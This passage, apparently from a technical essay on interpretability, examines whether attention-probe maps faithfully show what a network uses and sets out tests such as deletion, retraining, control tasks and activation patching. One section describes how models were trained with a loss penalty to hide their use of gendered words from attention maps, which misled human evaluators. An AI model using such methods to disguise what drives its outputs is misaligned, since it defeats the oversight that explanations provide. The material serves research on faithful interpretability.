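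This result applies almost directly to a one-head probe. If the weight $a_i$ can vary freely, the gradient with respect to it is the value $u_i$, and multiplying the two gives the signed contribution $a_i u_i$. Serrano and Smith also ranked by this product, which often needed slightly fewer removals than ranking by the gradient alone. For a probe, these better rankings require no extra computation.

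Even a good ranking can produce a late change of class. If a probe has zero bias and every position has a positive value, the output stays positive until the last position is removed, whatever the order. The number of removals then reflects how often the evidence occurs in the text. Chrysostomou and Aletras found something similar when they deleted words from the input and reran the whole model. Deleting the most attended word changed the prediction in 8.4% of cases with one form of attention and 5.4% with another, averaged over five encoders including BERT. Choosing the word by attention times gradient raised these figures only to 11.7% and 8.2%.

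### Training a model to hide what it uses

If a model can keep its predictions while its attention moves elsewhere, someone could exploit this on purpose. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained classifiers to use certain words without attending to them. They added a penalty to the loss that grows with the total weight on the set $I$ of words to hide:

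$$R = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in I} a_i\Big)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 0.69 if the hidden words hold half the weight and 0.01 if they hold 1%.

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. Pruthi and colleagues chose data in which most surgeons were men and most other physicians were women, so gendered words such as "she" and "Ms." helped to distinguish them. Another was to identify a person's gender from a biography, with labels based entirely on the pronouns. In the third, each text joined a film review to an unrelated Wikipedia sentence, and the words to hide were all those in the review. The simplest model applies a learned query directly to word vectors, as a one-head probe applies one to activations.

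| Task | Model | Attention on hidden words (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Word vectors | 51.4 → 1.3 | 96.3 → 96.2 |
| Occupation | LSTM | 50.3 → below 0.01 | 96.4 → 96.7 |
| Gender | Word vectors | 99.2 → 0.8 | 100 → 99.2 |
| Film review | Word vectors | 48.4 → 8.7 | 70.7 → 48.4 |
| Film review | LSTM | 77.7 → 0.07 | 76.9 → 61.0 |
| Film review | BERT | 59.0 → below 0.001 | 90.8 → 90.6 |

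The deception failed for the two smaller models on film reviews, where they had to hide nearly half of each text, but it worked in almost all other cases.

The models used the pronouns in two ways despite giving them tiny attention weights. The LSTM copied the pronouns' information into neighbouring activations, so it still identified gender correctly in over 99% of cases when Pruthi and colleagues set the pronouns' weights to exactly zero. The word-vector model cannot move information between words. It instead lengthened the pronouns' vectors to make up for their tiny weights, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test.

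A probe on a frozen network can lengthen its value vector, although it cannot lengthen the activations. Suppose "she" has an attention weight of 0.01 and a value of 300, while all other positions have values near zero. The word then contributes 3 to the output but is almost invisible on the attention map. This requires a direction along which the activation at "she" differs markedly from the others, which is quite likely when activations have thousands of dimensions. A map of signed contributions (attention weight times value) would show the word's effect.

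Copying is harder to detect because the signed contributions can also mark the wrong word, as they did with `return`. A frozen transformer copies information between positions even without a penalty that pushes attention away from the pronoun. The experiments show that a model may use a word even when its attention on that word is low, but ordinary probe training has no such penalty, so this may not be how probes usually behave.

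### Support and opposition

A position can strongly affect a prediction by counting against it. Attention weights are never negative, so highlighting a position by its weight implies that it supports the prediction. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a score has the correct sign by removing the position with the largest absolute score. The model's confidence in its prediction should fall if the score is positive and rise if the score is negative. The opposite result is called a violation.

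The table shows the share of violations on Yelp reviews, news articles, and VQA 2.0, a set of questions about images. The gradient is again taken with respect to the attention weight.

| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Attention × size of the gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

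On these datasets, removing the most attended position made the model *more* confident in 28% to 40% of cases. Liu and colleagues attribute this to attention weights having no sign. That is only part of the reason, because the scores in the third row have no sign either, yet they produce far fewer violations than attention alone. The size of the gradient helps identify a position that affects the prediction, and such a position usually supports the prediction, since at least one position must. Violations also became more common when Liu and colleagues added layers to the models.

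For a one-head probe with zero bias, attention times gradient equals a position's signed contribution to the output, but even the position with the largest contribution can fail the test. Suppose two positions have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and values of 1 and 5. Their contributions are 0.9 and 0.5, and the output is 1.4. Removing the first position shifts all the weight to the second and raises the output to 5, which counts as a violation. A negative value, by contrast, counts against a positive prediction whether one measures contributions or removal effects, but the attention weight does not show its sign.

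### What people conclude from the maps

Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students attention maps from their occupation classifiers and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students answered yes for 66% of the examples with the ordinary map and for none with the manipulated map, although that classifier also relied on gender. When asked how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions, they rated the ordinary map 3.00 out of 4 and the manipulated map 2.67. The sample was very small, but the students' answers agreed almost perfectly.

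*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) reports a larger study of 180 people without a background in machine learning. Participants saw photographs of birds and an image classifier's predictions, then judged on which images the classifier would be right or wrong. Eight groups also saw explanations, each group a different kind. The five groups that saw heatmaps did not judge the classifier statistically significantly better than the group that saw no explanations. Some other kinds of explanation did help, including one that shows how an image would have to differ for the classifier to make another prediction. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the usefulness of the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1, and that of the other explanations between 6.1 and 7.4.

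The title is broader than the study supports, because none of the five heatmaps shows attention weights. They come from class activation mapping, Grad-CAM, relevance propagation and two other attribution methods, applied to a convolutional network without an attention layer. If the groups were equal, each had 20 people, which is enough to detect a large benefit but could miss a moderate one. The study is still a reason for caution about showing people heatmaps of any kind. Its results aren't evidence about faithfulness, because a heatmap can correctly show what a model used without helping anyone predict the model's mistakes.

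### Which arguments apply to a frozen network

A one-head probe's output is an exact weighted sum, but this alone doesn't settle the dispute. The LSTM classifiers also compute an exact weighted sum, and Jain and Wallace could still change the classifiers' attention weights without changing the predictions.

The argument that weights are not free-standing numbers has little force for a probe on a single short text. On a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers each, the probe's query also has 4,096. If the text's 100 activations are linearly independent, then for any choice of positive weights on that text, some query produces them. The restriction takes effect only across many texts, because one query has to produce all 100,000 scores for a thousand texts of this length. An alternative map for a single text is therefore weak evidence against a probe's weights, but a second probe with different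 maps and equal accuracy on the whole dataset would be strong evidence. Freezing the network makes this comparison cleaner than Wiegreffe and Pinter's, because both probes would receive the same activations.

The test with equal weights also applies to attention probes, since mean probes weight all tokens equally. EleutherAI's one-head attention probes did worse than mean probes on some datasets, so there is little reason to explain predictions on those datasets by the attention weights. The weights might still find the concept, because a map can improve a lot with little change in the predictions, as it did on RoBERTa.

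The network's own attention is weaker as an explanation than a probe's, because many more layers process its weighted sums before the output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies prompts that tell a language model not to use a certain word. Where the model was most inclined to use the word, the word's mention in the prompt received 1.1% of the attention when the model used it and 1.2% when the model avoided it. The words "Do not" received 0.6% either way. Average attention was therefore nearly the same for opposite results, although averaging over heads and layers could hide a few heads that behave differently. The paper describes attention weights as a signal of routing, not a direct indicator of which information the model uses.

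The case for reading a probe's weights as an explanation is strongest when the values fall into two groups. Suppose four positions have weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and values of 4, 4, 0 and 0. The contributions are 2.0, 1.2, 0 and 0, and the removal effects are 0.80, 0.34, −0.36 and −0.36, so weights, contributions and removal effects all rank the positions in the same order. Moving the attention to the last two positions would change the output, so the prediction depends on where the weight is. Single words that signal uncertainty, such as "may", could produce this pattern. Printing the values shows whether the pattern is present. When it is, the LSTM experiments give no reason to distrust the weights.

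The case against using attention as an explanation begins with the same check. Anyone who has the values can multiply them by the weights to get a signed score, so there is rarely a reason to show the weights alone. Even the signed score is computed from activations that already contain information from other positions, and no reweighting inside the probe can undo that. Probes also face an objection that did not apply to the LSTM classifiers in the earlier dispute. The attention layer in those classifiers was part of the model whose predictions people wanted to explain, whereas a probe is separate from the network, so its weights can be faithful to the probe and still be wrong about the network.

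## How to test whether a location is faithful

Each of the three claims about a highlighted line needs its own experiment. Comparing the map with known bug locations tests whether the bug is there. Removing the line from the probe's weighted sum tests whether the probe relied on it. Changing the network's input or activations and measuring its output tests whether the network uses the line.

### Known locations and simple baselines

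The most direct test is to compare the probe's map with location labels that weren't used to train the probe or to choose its layer, heads or threshold. If no such labels exist, a researcher can create them by inserting the concept at a known location. For example, changing a `0` to a `1` in a correct loop puts a bug in a known place, and the map of the unchanged program shows what the probe highlights without the bug. A probe that locates inserted bugs may still fail on real ones, which may be subtler.

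If concepts favour certain positions, as bugs in Defects4J seem to favour the first line, a map should beat both random guesses and a ranking that uses only line number and length. It should also beat a linear probe that scores each position separately, because otherwise the attention layer doesn't help locate the concept.

Position can inflate a probe's accuracy too. Suppose two positions have equally many activations, with 80% labelled positive at one and 20% at the other. A probe that uses only the position gets an AUC of 0.80. To correct for this, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles the labels among the activations at each position and trains a control probe on the result. Shuffling preserves the share of positive labels at each position, so the control probe would also score about 0.80, and subtracting its score from the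 first probe's would leave about zero.

The paper's own probes predict whether patching (copying an activation from one run of a network into another) will succeed. At the layers the paper focuses on, they beat the control probes in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. So the probes pick up something in the activations besides their position.

### Bags with known evidence

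Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-MIL*, used bags of handwritten digits in which the role of every digit is known. They wanted to test a training method that ties attention more closely to the prediction. It trains two attention layers on the same activations, with a shared classifier. The main layer makes the prediction, and a "counterfactual" layer has to produce a different one from nearly the same attention scores. Let $F$ and $F'$ be the class outputs under the two layers, $s_j$ and $s'_j$ their scores for instance $j$, and $y$ the bag's label. The loss is

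$$\mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(F), y\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(F - F'), y\big) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_j |s_j - s'_j|$$

With two classes, the middle term is 0.69 if both layers produce the same outputs. It falls to 0.05 if the main layer's output is 2 higher for the right class and 1 lower for the wrong one. The last term keeps the scores close together (another version uses cosine distance). Training therefore favours models in which a small shift of attention changes the prediction, which was not true of many of the LSTM classifiers in the dispute over attention.

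In "Adjacent Pairs", the label depends on whether the bag contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4. In "Four Bags", it depends on whether the bag contains an 8, a 9, both or neither. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, first for finding the digits that support the label and then averaged over supporting and opposing digits.

| Bags | Map | Supporting | Supporting and opposing |
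|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent Pairs | Random scores | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| | Ordinary attention | 76.9 | 61.5 |
| | Ordinary model, each digit alone | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| | CAR-MIL attention | 85.7 | 84.6 |
| Four Bags | Random scores | 30.6 | 31.2 |
| | Ordinary attention | 86.8 | 53.1 |
| | Ordinary model, each digit alone | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| | CAR-MIL attention | 86.8 | 89.7 |

On Four Bags, the new training did not improve the results for supporting digits. The whole gain was in opposing digits. To find these with ordinary attention, Chraki and colleagues counted the least attended digits as opposition. On opposing digits alone, the scores implied by the two columns are 19.4 for ordinary attention, which is worse than random, and 92.6 for the counterfactual layer. Passing each digit through the ordinary model separately works nearly as well there and needs no new training. CAR-MIL has a clearer advantage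 on Adjacent Pairs, where a digit matters only if its neighbour is present.

On CAMELYON-16, where the tumour locations are known, good predictions again didn't guarantee an accurate map. TransMIL classified the slides with an AUC of 99.9 out of 100, but its map had a precision-recall area of only 28.2. Ordinary attention reached 93.2, and the two versions of CAR-MIL reached 94.8 and 91.7, so the new training made little difference to locating tumours. The method also can't validate the map of an already trained probe, because it produces a different probe.

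### Regions chosen by their attention

On most slides nobody has marked the tumour. Researchers can still check whether a highlighted patch differs from normal tissue, but an ordinary significance test assumes that they chose the patch before looking at the data. Attention selects unusual patches, so some of them will look abnormal even on a healthy slide.

Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, correct for this choice. For each patch above an attention threshold, they find the most similar patches in a set of normal tissue and take the most central of these as the reference. If $x$ and $x_{\text{ref}}$ are the two patches' feature vectors, with $d$ entries each, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, the test statistic is

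$$T = \frac{\lVert x - x_{\text{ref}} \rVert}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}$$

For two patches chosen in advance that differ only by noise, $T$ would follow a chi distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, the distribution of the length of a vector of $d$ independent standard normal numbers. The corrected p-value uses this distribution only over the values of $T$ at which the patch would still exceed the threshold and the procedure would still pick the same reference.

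Selecting a patch for its high attention tends to make $T$ larger, while selecting a similar reference makes it smaller, so the two choices bias an uncorrected test in opposite directions. In simulations with a mild attention threshold, the uncorrected test rejected fewer than the intended 5% of normal instances. With a threshold that only one normal instance in 10,000 exceeds, and no search for similar references, it rejected far more than 5%. The corrected test rejected close to 5% in both settings.

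On CAMELYON-16, the corrected test found a significant difference for 11 of the 297 selected patches on healthy slides (3.7%) and for 57.0% of the 1,962 selected patches on slides with large metastases. A Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of possible choices, left only 11.7% of the selected patches on the slides with large metastases significant.

When there are no location labels, the test provides a way to discard some highlighted patches, although a patch that isn't significant may still be tumour. The 57.0% doesn't measure location accuracy, since the selected patches on a tumour slide include healthy tissue. A patch can also differ from its reference because of staining or a fold. The test doesn't use the model's output, so even a significant patch may have had no effect on the prediction.

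### Control tasks and untrained networks

An accurate map doesn't show whether the network learned the concept or only the probe did. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed the control that Belinkov describes. To check a probe for parts of speech, they give each distinct word a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, then train the same kind of probe on these tags. They define the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random tags.

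Low selectivity is hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* reports a probe with 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This small gap made it the least selective probe in the paper, which contradicted the other experiments. Selectivity is based on the assumption that activations cannot contain the answer to a random task. But an activation usually reveals which word it belongs to, so a probe can answer by memorising a tag for each word.

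*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes a related objection, that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser. In the control task "love" always has the same tag, whereas a real tagger has to decide from context whether it is a noun or a verb. I would therefore treat low selectivity as leaving open what the probe used, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) does.

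One could adapt the control to coarse labels by picking 20 words at random and labelling a text positive if it contains any of them. The correct map is then known, and a probe's success at finding the words shows how well it can perform by recognising words alone.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replace a network's trained weights with random ones (all at once, progressively through the layers, or one layer at a time) and compare the saliency maps before and after. A map that stays the same cannot show what the network learned. For the function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$, so it changes when the weights do. In a second test, they train the model on shuffled labels, which should also change the map.

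According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some popular methods were insensitive to both the weights and the training data, including guided backpropagation, which blocks negative gradients during the backward pass. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passed the sanity check on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. If an image has one obvious object, the maps from a trained and an untrained network may both outline it, so their similarity doesn't always mean the method is bad.

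After randomising the network, one has to train a new attention probe, because the old query doesn't fit the new activations. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues did this in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025), using small language models they had trained on children's stories. Their probes use a weighted sum over all of a story's tokens to predict its topic, theme, style or narrative feature. On a fully re-initialised network with 35 million parameters, the probes still beat chance, with about 40% relative accuracy (accuracy as a share of the best score). When only the attention layers were disabled, relative accuracy was 50% to 80%.

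A random network still gives each word its own vector, and a story that mentions a pirate is probably about pirates, so a probe on that network could recognize pirate stories from the word "pirate" alone. If the probe put all its attention weight on that word, it would also locate the concept accurately. Accurate locations therefore don't show that a trained network learned the concept, unless a probe on an untrained network locates it less well.

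Finke and colleagues also found that softmax weights often concentrated on a single token, and that weights without the softmax predicted best "by far". This is another reason not to treat a sharp map as a sign of confidence.

### Deleting positions

To test what the probe relied on, one can remove positions from its weighted sum in order of their scores and track the output. For positions A, B and C in the earlier example, removing them in order of attention raises the output from 1.06 to 2.5 and then lowers it to −2, while removing them in order of signed contribution lowers it at each step.

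On breast cancer slides, Chraki and colleagues found similar non-monotonic confidence curves for a standard attention model when they removed patches in order of attention. CAR-MIL's confidence fell steadily, but they ranked its patches by the difference between the two layers' attention scores. The comparison therefore changes both the model and the ranking rule, and a better ranking might have smoothed the standard model's curve too. A steady fall is also too strict a standard, because removing a position that supports the prediction can still raise the output, as it does for A.

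Deleting the text itself and rerunning the network also removes the information other activations had received from it, but the network then has to process an unusual input. This can make the test misleading for bugs. Deleting the faulty loop line from the example function stops the rest from running, so a good bug probe should become *more* confident that there is a bug. Replacing the line with its corrected version avoids this problem.

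Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of removing a word so that their results would depend less on any one of them. They cut the word out, blocked attention to it, or replaced it with a mask token. They also compared their test of signs with common deletion measures, which remove or keep up to half of the input. Those measures gave nearly the same scores whether or not the top-ranked position had the wrong sign, probably because one position matters little when half the text is missing.

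### What retraining repairs

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much unusual inputs reduce a network's accuracy. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the input with a constant value cut its accuracy to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to recognise the object, and the original network failed mainly because it had never been trained on such images.

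The "remove and retrain" benchmark (ROAR) removes the pixels that an attribution map scores highest from every training and test image, trains new networks from scratch, and measures their accuracy. If the map is good, removing these pixels should lower accuracy more than removing random ones. Simple gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random removal.

Hooker and colleagues showed why retraining matters using artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They ranked the informative features last. Without retraining, removing features in this order quickly lowered accuracy, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

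However, because ROAR retrains the model, it measures which features matter in the dataset rather than in one particular model, as *GANMEX* (2020) points out. Suppose an image has two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, and its label equals the first pixel. If a badly trained model relies on the second pixel, a faithful map marks the second pixel. Removing that pixel doesn't lower a retrained model's accuracy, so the faithful map fails the test. A map that always marks the first pixel passes, even though it contains no information about the model.

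In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove a result of this kind and show that the problem also arises in practice. Blurring a map cannot add information about the model, yet blurring existing maps improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another way of smearing them did so in 74. The test favours connected regions because neighbouring pixels can make up for a single missing pixel but not for a missing block. On photographs of birds, a retrained network reached 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% when one random rectangle of the same area was removed. Smoothing a tumour map could therefore improve its ROAR result without making it more faithful.

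*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that retraining also lets the new model use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If a map selects a bird-shaped region for removal, the outline of the hole may still identify the bird.

Retraining an attention probe takes far less compute than retraining an image network, since only a few thousand parameters change. But if a probe retrained without the highlighted activations does just as well, the original probe may still have relied on them. The network may have copied the same information to other positions, and only the retrained probe learned to use it there.

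### Agreement between training runs

If the labels determine a location, probes from separate training runs should agree on it. One can check this by training several probes on the same frozen activations and comparing the rankings of their signed contributions. If each probe has several heads, it makes sense to add up the contributions across heads first, because the first head of one probe need not correspond to the first head of another.

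Training the probe on different samples of the texts is a stricter test than changing the random seed, which may not be enough. A probe whose query and value vector both start at zero has no random starting point, so two runs on the same texts in the same order produce identical maps whatever the seed.

Disagreement between equally accurate probes is more informative than agreement, because probes that agree may all have learned the same shortcut, such as the ink circles around tumours.

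### Changing the frozen network

To test whether the network itself uses a concept, one first chooses an output to measure. For example, one could ask a language model what the example function returns for the list `[3, 5, 7, 9]`. The faulty function starts its loop at 1, so it adds 5 and 9 and returns 14. If the loop started at 0, it would add 3 and 7 and return 10. If changing the `1` to a `0` changes the model's answer from 14 to 10, the answer depends on the loop bound.

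Patching tests a particular activation. One runs the model on both programs and copies the activation at the loop bound from the corrected run into the faulty one. If $p$ is the probability of answering 10, the share of the change that the patch reproduces is

$$\frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{faulty}}}{p_{\text{corrected}} - p_{\text{faulty}}}$$

If the probability is 0.1 for the faulty program, 0.9 for the corrected one and 0.7 after patching, the patch recovers a 0.75 share of the difference. Patching another position in the same way provides a baseline. Patching is a milder change than reversing an attention head, because the copied activation comes from an ordinary program.

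Patching at the loop bound in a late layer may have no effect if later tokens have already received the information, so one should try several layers. Even a large effect shows only that the model uses the loop bound to work out the answer. Testing whether it uses the fact that the bound is *wrong* requires measuring a different output, such as its answer when asked whether the function does what its description says.

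Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, show that models can encode information they don't use. They asked two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs, and probed the activations of the image patches for the right answer. To score "yellow", for example, the probe ranks the model's vocabulary by how well each word matches a patch's activation, then counts how many competing colours rank below "yellow". A logistic regression combines these scores across layers. A second probe checks whether the activations identify the object.

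When LLaVA answered wrongly, the probes found evidence for both the object and the right answer in 84.4% of cases. For Qwen, the figure was 70.0%. A probe can be mistaken, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound. Let $m$ be the share of errors in which the probes find no evidence, and $m_-$ the share in which they find none after noise has partly hidden the object. The share of errors with unused evidence is then at least

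$$1 - \frac{m}{m_-}$$

This gives 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. For LLaVA, $m$ is 0.156, so $m_-$ is about 0.69. The bound assumes that when the evidence is truly missing, the probes fail to detect it at least as often as they do on the noisy images. That could be false if a probe predicts a fire engine's colour from its shape, since noise over the object also hides the shape.

The models' own attention located objects very well. A classifier that used attention from the object's name to the image patches detected evidence of the object with an AUC of 1.00 on LLaVA and 0.96 on Qwen. For evidence of colour, material or shape, classifiers that used attention reached only 0.67 to 0.83. Attention to the right object is therefore weak evidence that the model has encoded a given property of that object, and even weaker evidence that the model will use that property.

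To test directly whether the model uses the information in an object's patches, Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention from the text to those patches in every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found evidence and 12% of those in which they had not. The difference supports their account, because attending more to a region should help more if the region contains the answer. But about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained, so increasing attention to the object is often not enough to make the model use the information.

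### Testing one bug probe

A one-head probe on a frozen language model might classify the example function as buggy and highlight the loop line. The tests below start with the probe's predictions and end with the network's own output.

1. Replace the learned attention weights with equal ones, as in the test of efficient probing's queries. If the probe classifies new programs equally well, its predictions don't depend on where it attends, and the attention map doesn't explain them.
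2. Plant bugs on known lines of new programs, and add real bugs with their repairs. If the map finds them no more often than a linear probe or a ranking by line number and length, reject the claim that attention helps to locate bugs.
3. Train more probes on different samples of programs. If equally accurate probes highlight different lines, the labels don't determine the location, and one map is poor evidence of where the bug is.
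4. Re-initialise the language model, train a new probe on it, and repeat the location test. If the new probe finds as many bugs, the locations are no evidence that the original model learned anything about bugs. The original map may still be accurate.
5. Remove the loop line from the probe's weighted sum. If the output falls no more than it does without a random set of as many tokens, reject the claim that the probe relied on the activations at that line. If the output rises, those activations were holding it down.
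6. Correct the loop bound and run the network and the probe again. If the probe's output stays high, it was responding to something other than this bug, even if the map marked the right line.
7. Ask the language model what the function returns, and patch the activations of the loop line at the layer the probe uses. If correcting the text changes the answer but the patch does not, the model doesn't use those activations for this answer, however well the probe can detect the bug from them.
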